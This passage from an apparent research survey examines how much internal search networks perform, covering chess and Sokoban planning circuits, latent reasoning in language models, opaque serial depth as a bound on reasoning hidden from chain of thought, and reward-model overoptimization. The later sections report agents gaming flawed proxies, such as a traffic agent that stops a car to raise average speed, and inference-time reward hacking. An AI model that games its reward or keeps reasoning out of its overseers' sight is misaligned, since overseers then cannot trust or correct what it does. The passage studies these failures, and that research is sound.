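The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and setting the main L12H12 connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last block of computation in the final layer.

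The winning line Leela missed involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and Leela preferred a quiet move in 68.3 percent. Nearly half the puzzles ended in checkmate. In 97.0 percent of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela preferred, so a one-step search using that estimate would usually have avoided the mistake.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They scored the moves favored at each layer with formulas from an old version of Stockfish that measure features such as king safety and threats, and found that the favored moves became increasingly safe in the late layers. They then adjusted the activations in the next-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000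 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but it doesn't prove that every recovered answer came from look-ahead. In the general set, the same adjustment solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so a general push towards aggression would produce some correct answers that the network had never computed. A narrower test linked the lost answers to look-ahead more directly. It covered forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the one L12H12 connection stopped that move from being the top choice in 29.9 percent of them. In the rest, the answer must have had other support, possibly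 from other look-ahead mechanisms as well as simple heuristics.

The training target does not explain the mistakes. Leela's network learns to match the results of tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. Such positions probably never came up in training, where preferring safety would usually have been sensible. The final layer helps the full engine on puzzles that Leela already solves, but on forgotten puzzles the engine needs more search with the final layer's preferences than with those of the next-to-last layer.

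A network's internal search can be stronger than it looks from the network's choices. A fairly small change near the output can also make a system act on plans it had already computed but not used.

Sandmann and colleagues also had the preferences at each layer play in a tournament, always choosing the favorite move.

| Layers completed | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
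| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| 15 | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 rating points, more than the first twelve combined, but these figures don't measure the gain from each step of look-ahead. A layer is a stage of computation that may process several future moves at once or none. Switching off the later layers also removes the parts that turn intermediate results into a choice of move. A low rating may therefore mean that the network contains useful information that has not yet reached the squares used to compute the output.

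### Giving a Sokoban network more time

Researchers can't let Leela's network run for longer on a position, but they can let some networks that play Sokoban run for longer. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The most studied of these networks uses a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps its activations from one step to the next. The usual version has three layers, which run three times before each move. The network learns by trial and error, from rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for each step, without a built-in planning program or model of the rules.

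In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters on levels with four boxes. They then gave it thinking steps, in which it received the same picture of the level again and its chosen moves had no effect. Six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, but the rate declined slightly beyond 16. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it.

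For each square, a probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box from there, and together these predictions formed a plan. The plan became longer and more accurate with extra thinking steps. Once the plan had formed, the probe could predict at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The network had also learned to give itself more time to plan. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Its plan improved about 60 percent faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. Giving the network six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles. Training can therefore teach a network some control over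 how long it plans, as well as how to plan.

A network can form a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a larger network that processes each position in a single pass and keeps nothing from earlier steps. A probe could read long plans from this network too, and the plans formed over its early and middle layers. But it solved 59.4 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6 percent for the recurrent network.

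### Plans that change before the agent moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another network of the same design. When they held its agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, its plan became more accurate over those rounds. The plan appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several parts developing at once.

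In one level, the network's first plan was to push a box along the shortest route, which led through a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few rounds, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. In other examples, the network changed which box should go to which target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the network evaluating its plans, but they support this only with examples, mostly from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see.

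Their evidence that the network uses its plans is stronger. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. Without intervention, the network chose the short path. They then altered its activations to mark the short path as unused and the first step of the long path as planned.

| Layer altered | Agent takes the long path | Same, with random changes | Box takes the long path | Same, with random changes |
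|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in 2024 about calling the process search. They looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value in the activations but did not find one. They also found at most a weak relationship between how many thinking steps a level needed and how many positions A* had to examine to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best.

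The comparison with A* is weak evidence against search. The A* heuristic was just the total distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls, and different levels would be hard for a search with a better heuristic. Taufeeque and colleagues noted that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

### How the network extends and drops a route

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's parameters as well as its activations and found much of the missing mechanism. The network's three layers contain 96 channels, each a grid of activations matching the squares of the level. The study found that 59 of these channels store planned moves. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high activation on a square means the plan is to push a box right from there. Some channels store moves up to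 about 10 steps ahead, and others up to about 50.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks possible pushes next to the boxes and next to the targets.
2. At each application of a layer, it extends these marks by about a square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The connections that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.
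3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along a route that has reached a dead end and weaken it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

Experiments support this account. When the researchers stopped the 59 planning channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Blocking the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5 percent, while blocking a random 37 of the planning channels cut it by 41.3 percent. In one level, the researchers changed the negative activations at a dead end to positive ones, and the network kept a route that ran through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

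The network therefore generates alternatives, drops some and selects one, but its evaluation is crude. It does not seem to count the steps in each route. It usually chooses a shorter route because its two ends meet sooner and the completed route then suppresses the others. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two partial routes in the activations, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

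They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer because it plans internally and its activations work like estimates of value. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads the requirement for an explicitly represented objective. The network represents targets and favors routes that reach them, but the training penalty for each step appears only as a side effect of how quickly routes grow. A strict reader could say that the network searches without representing the full objective of its search.

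The same structures appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately, so they are not an accident of one training run. They may still be specific to this network design and this game. Each layer passes information between neighboring squares, which suits a puzzle where boxes move one square at a time. A transformer might learn something different. The account also does not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

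### Changing the depth by changing the weights

The circuit analysis also explains why the network fails on some large levels. It trained only on 10-by-10 grids. To run it on larger grids, the researchers replaced its last stage, which accepts only the original size, with probes that read the next move from the activations. The network could then solve some much larger levels, but on a winding 40-by-40 level its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. This limit applies to one continuous route, whereas the earlier 50-step figure covers moves of several boxes and the agent's walks between them.

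In the 2024 study, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it had. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2. Activations then persisted over longer distances, and the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved the winding level at 40 by 40. Before the change, it had solved that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

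Increasing the weights further can make the plan unstable. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The paper is inconsistent here, since according to its main text a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a level of that size. Still, a modest change to existing weights more than doubled the depth of a usable plan on some levels, with no further training. The original limit therefore came from how quickly the plan faded rather than from the lack of a procedure for extending it.

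### When planning appears during training

In the Sokoban networks, planning appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the benefit from thinking steps developed within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues tested their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better a probe could read the network's plan at a given stage, the more extra levels the network solved when given extra time to think. The network reliably used that time only once the plan was fairly well formed.

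One measurement in the 2025 study looks like a sudden threshold. It tracks the connections that let one direction suppress another, using the formula

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

where s is the average strength of a direction's connection to itself and c is the average strength of its connections to other directions. The result rose sharply from −1 to +1, reaching +1 after 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the way through training.

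The formula exaggerates how sudden the change was. It gives +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however close to zero they are. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same result as 0.5 and −0.2, roughly their values at the end of training. The measurement therefore shows when the connections acquired the right signs, but they kept strengthening long afterwards. It doesn't show that the network's ability to plan jumped at that point.

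### Why nobody has counted the candidates

These studies give rough figures for depth, but none shows how many candidates a network compares. Cruz chose puzzles with two good lines, so that experiment could detect a second line but was not designed to detect more. Leela might also evaluate many moves briefly and drop them in early layers, where probes trained on the winning line would not detect them.

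Counting is difficult in Sokoban for a different reason. The network stores directions on squares instead of complete routes, and routes that share squares also share activations. If a partly formed plan has three junctions with two directions still active at each, those activations could represent as many as eight routes, yet the network may never evaluate any whole route. Researchers could reasonably count this as eight candidates or as three two-way choices. A hand-coded tree search avoids this ambiguity because it examines positions one by one and can keep a tally, such as the 400 rounds that Leela's engine can add outside its network. None of these studies offers a way to convert activations into a comparable number.

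## How much search language models do, within one pass and in written reasoning

Language models can search in the text they write, which Leela's network can't do. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, and the model then reads that token and everything before it to produce the next.

Within a pass, each token has its own column of activations, and the same layers process all the columns in parallel. A layer can use information from earlier columns, but only what lower layers computed there. A longer prompt gives the model more columns, but if each layer counts as one step, no chain of computation within a pass can have more steps than the network has layers. Writing lifts this limit because each new token enters at the bottom layer, so the computation can continue through all the layers again. A model with 100 layers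 can take up to 100 sequential steps before it writes its first token, and up to 50,000 by the time it writes its 500th.

People can read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, more easily than its activations, so it matters for safety how much reasoning happens outside the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a token of written reasoning. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this measure in 2026, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on it.

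### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations at the line break represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and changed the earlier words to fit. In 25 other poems, they inserted an unrelated word such as "green" into the activations at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

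Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that called for one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. In one example, a 9-billion-parameter model had followed a line about a bird's wing with one ending in "sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote about bathing in a golden light instead. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one normally did.

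To check whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Even models with 1 billion parameters planned this way, so the behavior doesn't require a large network.

When these models write poems, they look ahead by choosing a line's last word and then writing towards it, whereas a chess program looks ahead move by move. The poems provide little evidence that the models evaluate their options. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both candidates for the last word, but nobody has shown that the model scores them against each other.

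A medical example from the Anthropic study comes closer to search. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had the model name one further symptom to ask about. Its activations most strongly represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but also represented diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia representation, it suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits gallbladder or bile duct disease. The model had therefore represented more than one diagnosis, weighted them differently and acted on the strongest, without writing out any reasoning.

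### Searching a graph in a single pass

Researchers measure search depth with artificial problems because tasks like writing a poem or making a diagnosis don't have a known number of steps. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, here one-way. Given a start and a goal, the network has to name the next point on a route between them.

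The same problem can take the form of a proof. Suppose Alice is a mammal, and the task is to prove that she can shiver. Mammals have fur and are warm-blooded. Animals with fur shed, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. The first step could be "Alice has fur" or "Alice is warm-blooded", and the network has to look two steps ahead to pick the one that leads to the goal.

A transformer can look much further ahead than one step per layer. If one layer has computed that B is four steps from A and that C is four steps from B, the next layer can combine these results to find that C is eight steps from A, so the distance can double at every layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a sufficiently wide transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead when choosing where to go next. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with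 ten.

Saparov and colleagues found that training can produce this doubling procedure. They trained a six-layer network on 883 million examples of graphs with up to 41 points, with easy and hard cases equally common, and it solved new graphs almost perfectly. They traced which activations influenced the answer and found the procedure in almost all the examples they analyzed. The procedure runs from every point at once, so on these graphs the network searches with great depth and complete breadth. It needs no heuristic because it can check directly whether a route reaches the goal.

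However, the network learned this only from carefully chosen examples. Random graphs seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when the task required five. A network trained on problems of up to 12 steps could also solve problems of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones. Its layers didn't always combine the longest routes available, because training had never required it.

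Larger graphs made learning harder, and larger networks didn't help. With eight layers, the chance that a training run succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Training failed to find the procedure, even though eight layers were probably enough. Ma and Sojoudi's construction can look 33 steps ahead with eight layers, and the 41-point graphs never required more than 20.

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) offers a clue about what larger networks learn instead of search. The networks had to tell whether one point could be reached from another in graphs of 100 points. Wider networks did better when the points formed a grid, but not when they formed separate chains, probably because points on a grid have positions that a network can compare instead of following links. In these experiments, extra size improved a heuristic more readily than it produced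 search. All these networks were tiny and trained on a single task, so the results don't set a limit for large language models. Saparov and colleagues thought that much larger networks might learn to search.

### Steps that large models take without writing them down

Early tests found little search within a single pass of a large model. In a quick experiment in 2024, a researcher gave GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, several lists of digits, each paired with a position, and asked which list had the largest digit at its position. The model did best when it could write out its reasoning. It did less well when it had to answer immediately, even when the question came first and it could evaluate each list as it read. When the question came after the lists, the model had to compare them while processing the last few tokens, and it couldn't do this at all. But it also struggled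 to look up a single digit that way, so the comparison may not have been the main difficulty.

More recent measurements count hops, the facts a model must look up in sequence. "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" has two hops, because the model must recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on a set of such questions and required them to answer immediately. Some tests added filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Filler gives the model extra columns in which to compute without adding information.

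| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer scores below 5 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned out of sight. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, and the improvement since GPT-4 suggests that newer models can do better.

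These answers can come from real intermediate steps. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that its activations represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento.

Models are much better at recalling facts in parallel than in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, got 85.7 percent of questions right when it had to recall two numbers and add them. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, its score fell to 7.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89.0 to 36.0 percent. The extra step adds only one more fact to recall, but the model can't start on it until it has the sum.

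The number of hops measures depth imperfectly, however, because recalling facts is itself difficult. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75 percent of four-hop questions right. How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models trained on invented facts could not combine two of them in one pass, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew, even though this took the same number of steps.

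Each of these questions also has a single correct sequence of steps, so a model that can take three such steps has shown depth but not breadth.

### What more text adds, and what more attempts add

Filler lets researchers test the effect of extra columns without extra depth. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems.

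| What came before the answer | What it mainly added | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | | 45.2% |
| The problem five times | Parallel computation | 51.2% |
| The problem and the numbers 1 to 300 | Parallel computation | 51.0% |
| The problem and 12,000 tokens for reasoning | Depth, with room to compare and check | 90.6% |

Extra columns added 6 percentage points, and written reasoning added 45. Repeating the problem more times soon stopped helping. On a set of arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2 percent when each problem appeared once, 58.5 percent with three copies, 60.4 percent with ten and 59.9 percent with forty.

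The ability to use repeats appeared fairly suddenly as models improved. With ten copies of each arithmetic problem, GPT-5.1's score fell slightly, from 15.7 to 13.5 percent, while GPT-5.2's rose from 25.0 to 33.3 percent. Greenblatt estimated that once a model passes this threshold, repeats let it solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long, and that this advantage then stays roughly constant. The benefit from filler grew more smoothly. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, already benefited from repeats or filler, so models had this ability well before he measured it.

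Written reasoning can add breadth and evaluation as well as depth, because a model can list several approaches, try one, notice a mistake and return to another. The 45 points therefore don't measure depth alone. An immediate answer can also take more than one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which compares short answers with reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens, notes that an answer of m tokens takes m passes. It had to allow 256 tokens for programming tasks because a function doesn't fit in a few tokens. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a study of nine models, found that step-by-step writing could help with every kind of task tested, including tasks outside mathematics such as calendar planning and navigation.

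Language models often keep writing out reasoning after they have settled on an answer, so the length of the text overstates the depth of the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated after each step of a model's reasoning how likely it was to give each answer. Models typically moved through several temporary guesses and then settled on an answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps didn't change the probability of the final answer. Stopping models when they settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

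Drawing more samples increases breadth, but it helps only if at least one sample is correct and there is a way to identify it. One of Greenblatt's questions asked for the element whose atomic number is the age at which the mathematician Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, since 76 plus 6 is 82. Without filler or written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20 percent of the time, so five independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 67 percent of the time. Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts, so even a perfect judge could not have found a correct answer among them.

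When sampling does produce correct answers, additional samples help less and less, as in Qin and Zhang's story-compression test. Their protein-design experiment improved evaluation instead, because feedback on failed attempts helped the system choose what to try next.

A model can also write out a tree search. Depth-first search follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to the last point with an unexplored option. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer network can do this if it writes down every point it visits. Each pass only has to find a link to a point not yet in the text, or go back if there is none. The size of a one-layer network has to grow with the square of the number of points, while that of a two-layer network grows only slightly faster than the number of points. They also proved that training can produce this behavior, but only for a simplified network and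 a specially designed set of examples.

Writing the search out made learning easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer networks to continue a written depth-first search. The networks learned to do this for every graph size tested, but they needed more training as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but no less computation. Large graphs were also difficult when the researchers split each step in two, so that the network first selected a visited point to continue from and then chose where to go.

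Written search is also narrow, because the model considers candidates one after another. If describing and judging a candidate takes 20 tokens, a budget of 12,000 tokens covers 600 candidates. With three options at each step, that is enough to examine every position up to five steps ahead (363 in total) but not six (1,092). A model that reasons in writing therefore depends on its heuristic to suggest good candidates, much as chess grandmasters do.

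### Shallow circuits and what they can build

Some writers on AI safety describe language models as collections of shallow circuits. In this view, a forward pass has too few sequential steps for a general search but is wide enough to hold an enormous number of these circuits. Each circuit detects a type of situation and produces a useful response, and written reasoning strings these responses together. One proponent guessed that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion such circuits, but called the number extremely speculative.

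The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 fits this description. The Anthropic researchers found that it uses two shortcuts in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

Supporters also point to how models behave. When models get stuck, they often try one strategy after another and learn little from earlier failures. When they cheat on a task, they tend to do so opportunistically, without hiding it or making it part of a larger plan. If this view is right, most of the optimization happened in training, and a model is less likely to find an extreme solution that nobody foresaw. Making it safe would then mostly mean finding and weakening bad circuits.

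Critics accept much of the description but reject the conclusion. A computer consists of logic gates that each do almost nothing, yet it can run any search program. Human thought may also rely on crude mechanisms at each moment, and people still make long plans. One supporter of a similar view concedes that any computation can count as a collection of heuristics if the collection is large enough, so the description alone rules out very little. The proponent who made the guess about circuits also acknowledged that long reasoning might chain enough of them together to make the argument irrelevant.

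The critics are right about what is possible in principle. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer network, as shallow as a useful transformer can be, can search an entire graph by writing down where it has been. The shallow-circuits view could still be right about how today's models usually behave. The temporary guesses that Scalena and colleagues observed show that models consider more than one answer, but a model could produce the same pattern by trying familiar methods until one gave a confident result.

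### Whether ten bits per token add up

People in this debate also disagree about how much each written token can contribute. By a common rough estimate, a token carries about ten bits, enough to select one of 1,024 alternatives. Proponents of the shallow-circuits view call this a bottleneck. They argue that a general search needs to keep track of a detailed model of the world, but a language model that has used all its layers can send only one token back to the first layer.

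One reply is that the model can draw on more than the tokens it has written. Later columns can also use the activations in earlier ones, which hold far more than ten bits. But this information only moves upwards, so it can pass through at most about a hundred layers before the model has to output a token. Another reply is that the bits accumulate, so if each token adds ten bits of optimization, a thousand tokens would add 10,000. Skeptics doubt that bits of optimization can simply be added together.

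The bits from each token can sometimes be added. Suppose a model writes the best plan for the earlier planner's problem, with 30 options at each of eight steps, using one token per step. Each token selects one of 30 options, which is worth 4.9 bits, and the eight tokens together are worth 39.3 bits. If the model takes 500 tokens to describe the same plan, the text carries about 5,000 bits by the usual estimate, but the plan still represents 39.3 bits of optimization. Most of the extra bits only choose between different ways of saying the same thing. A program that printed random words would produce more than ten bits per token without optimizing anything.

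Results are therefore a better guide to the amount of search than the length of the text. Written reasoning doubled the share of competition problems that Opus 4.5 solved, from 45.2 to 90.6 percent. Measured against the model's immediate answers, doubling the chance of success counts as one bit, although 12,000 tokens would carry about 120,000 bits. An average over fairly easy problems hides the largest gains. If reasoning reliably solves a problem that the model would otherwise get right one time in a million, it counts as almost 20 bits.

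## Experiments that apply stronger selection to a flawed objective

In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiment, exact search produced worse translations than beam search because probability was a poor proxy for translation quality. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that the true objective falls while the proxy still rises. To measure it, researchers need to know the scores on both the proxy and the true objective, and to strengthen the selection without changing the proxy.

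### A gold score and an imperfect copy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train language models to give answers that people like. Because human ratings are expensive, they first train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the gold model's choices. Then they optimized answers for the proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

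They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, with the divergence measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The gold score is 0 for the original model, and one unit is a standard deviation. The number a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower the score. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held up.

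### A peak at 1,400 candidates

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score is d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1 for large n, so the score peaks at about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
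| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten candidates give 72 percent of the largest possible gain. After its peak, the score declines slowly and is still at 93 percent of its maximum with 60,000 candidates. It returns to its starting level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates.

A better proxy moves the peak a long way. The next table keeps a at 1 and changes only b.

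| b | d at the peak | Candidates at the peak | Highest gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.25 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.18 | 2.78 | 6,100 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 200 billion | 2.50 |

Reducing b from 0.20 to 0.18 more than quadruples the number of candidates at the peak, because that number grows exponentially with the square of d. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy models got larger. The amount of selection at which overoptimization starts therefore varies, even for one method and one kind of task.

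The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, while the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence can't be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

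A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model therefore did not overoptimize sooner, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from training methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

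### Why the true score falls

Random error alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. On average, the true score then rises by half as much as the proxy score, so answers that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy have true scores about 2 points above the mean. Stronger selection wastes some effort on noise, but the true score keeps rising.

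Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher. Selection then favors longer and longer answers, even ones that are far too long.

The location of a proxy's errors matters more than their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. The ranking stays correct even though every score is wrong, so best-of-n does no harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built proxies that matched the true score except among the highest-rated answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. When this affected only the top 5 percent of answers, a gentler selection rule beat best-of-n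 by about 10 percent with about 50 or more candidates. A set of 50 candidates has a 92 percent chance of including at least one from the top 5 percent, so the search nearly always chooses from the region where the proxy is wrong.

Khalaf and colleagues call the point where the true score starts to fall the hacking threshold. They describe three other possible curves, in which the true score rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises. Their theorem that best-of-n can produce at most one turning point for any bounded true score is too general. Suppose good answers are those that the proxy ranks in the top 1 in 30, except that answers in the top 1 in 30,000 are bad unless they are also in the top 1 in 30 million. The chance of choosing a good answer is then 3 percent with one candidate, 97 percent with a thousand, 3 percent with a million and almost 100 percent with a billion.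 A smooth trend over the tested range may therefore not continue beyond it.

### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

The curves so far bend gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found sudden changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents had lower true scores. In four of those five, the true score dropped sharply at a particular network size, and the agent's behavior changed at the same point.

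In one traffic simulation, an agent controls cars joining a highway. The true objective includes short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars before the highway and never merged. Suppose all 21 cars would travel at 20 meters per second if one of them merged. If that car stops instead and the other 20 speed up to 22, the average speed rises to almost 21, even though the stopped car never arrives.

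A change like this can be abrupt even if capability grows smoothly. Merging and waiting are separate strategies with little in between, so the agent's behavior changes suddenly once it can find the strategy with the higher proxy score. Best-of-n usually selects among many slightly different answers, which makes its curve smoother, and averaging over hundreds of questions smooths it further.

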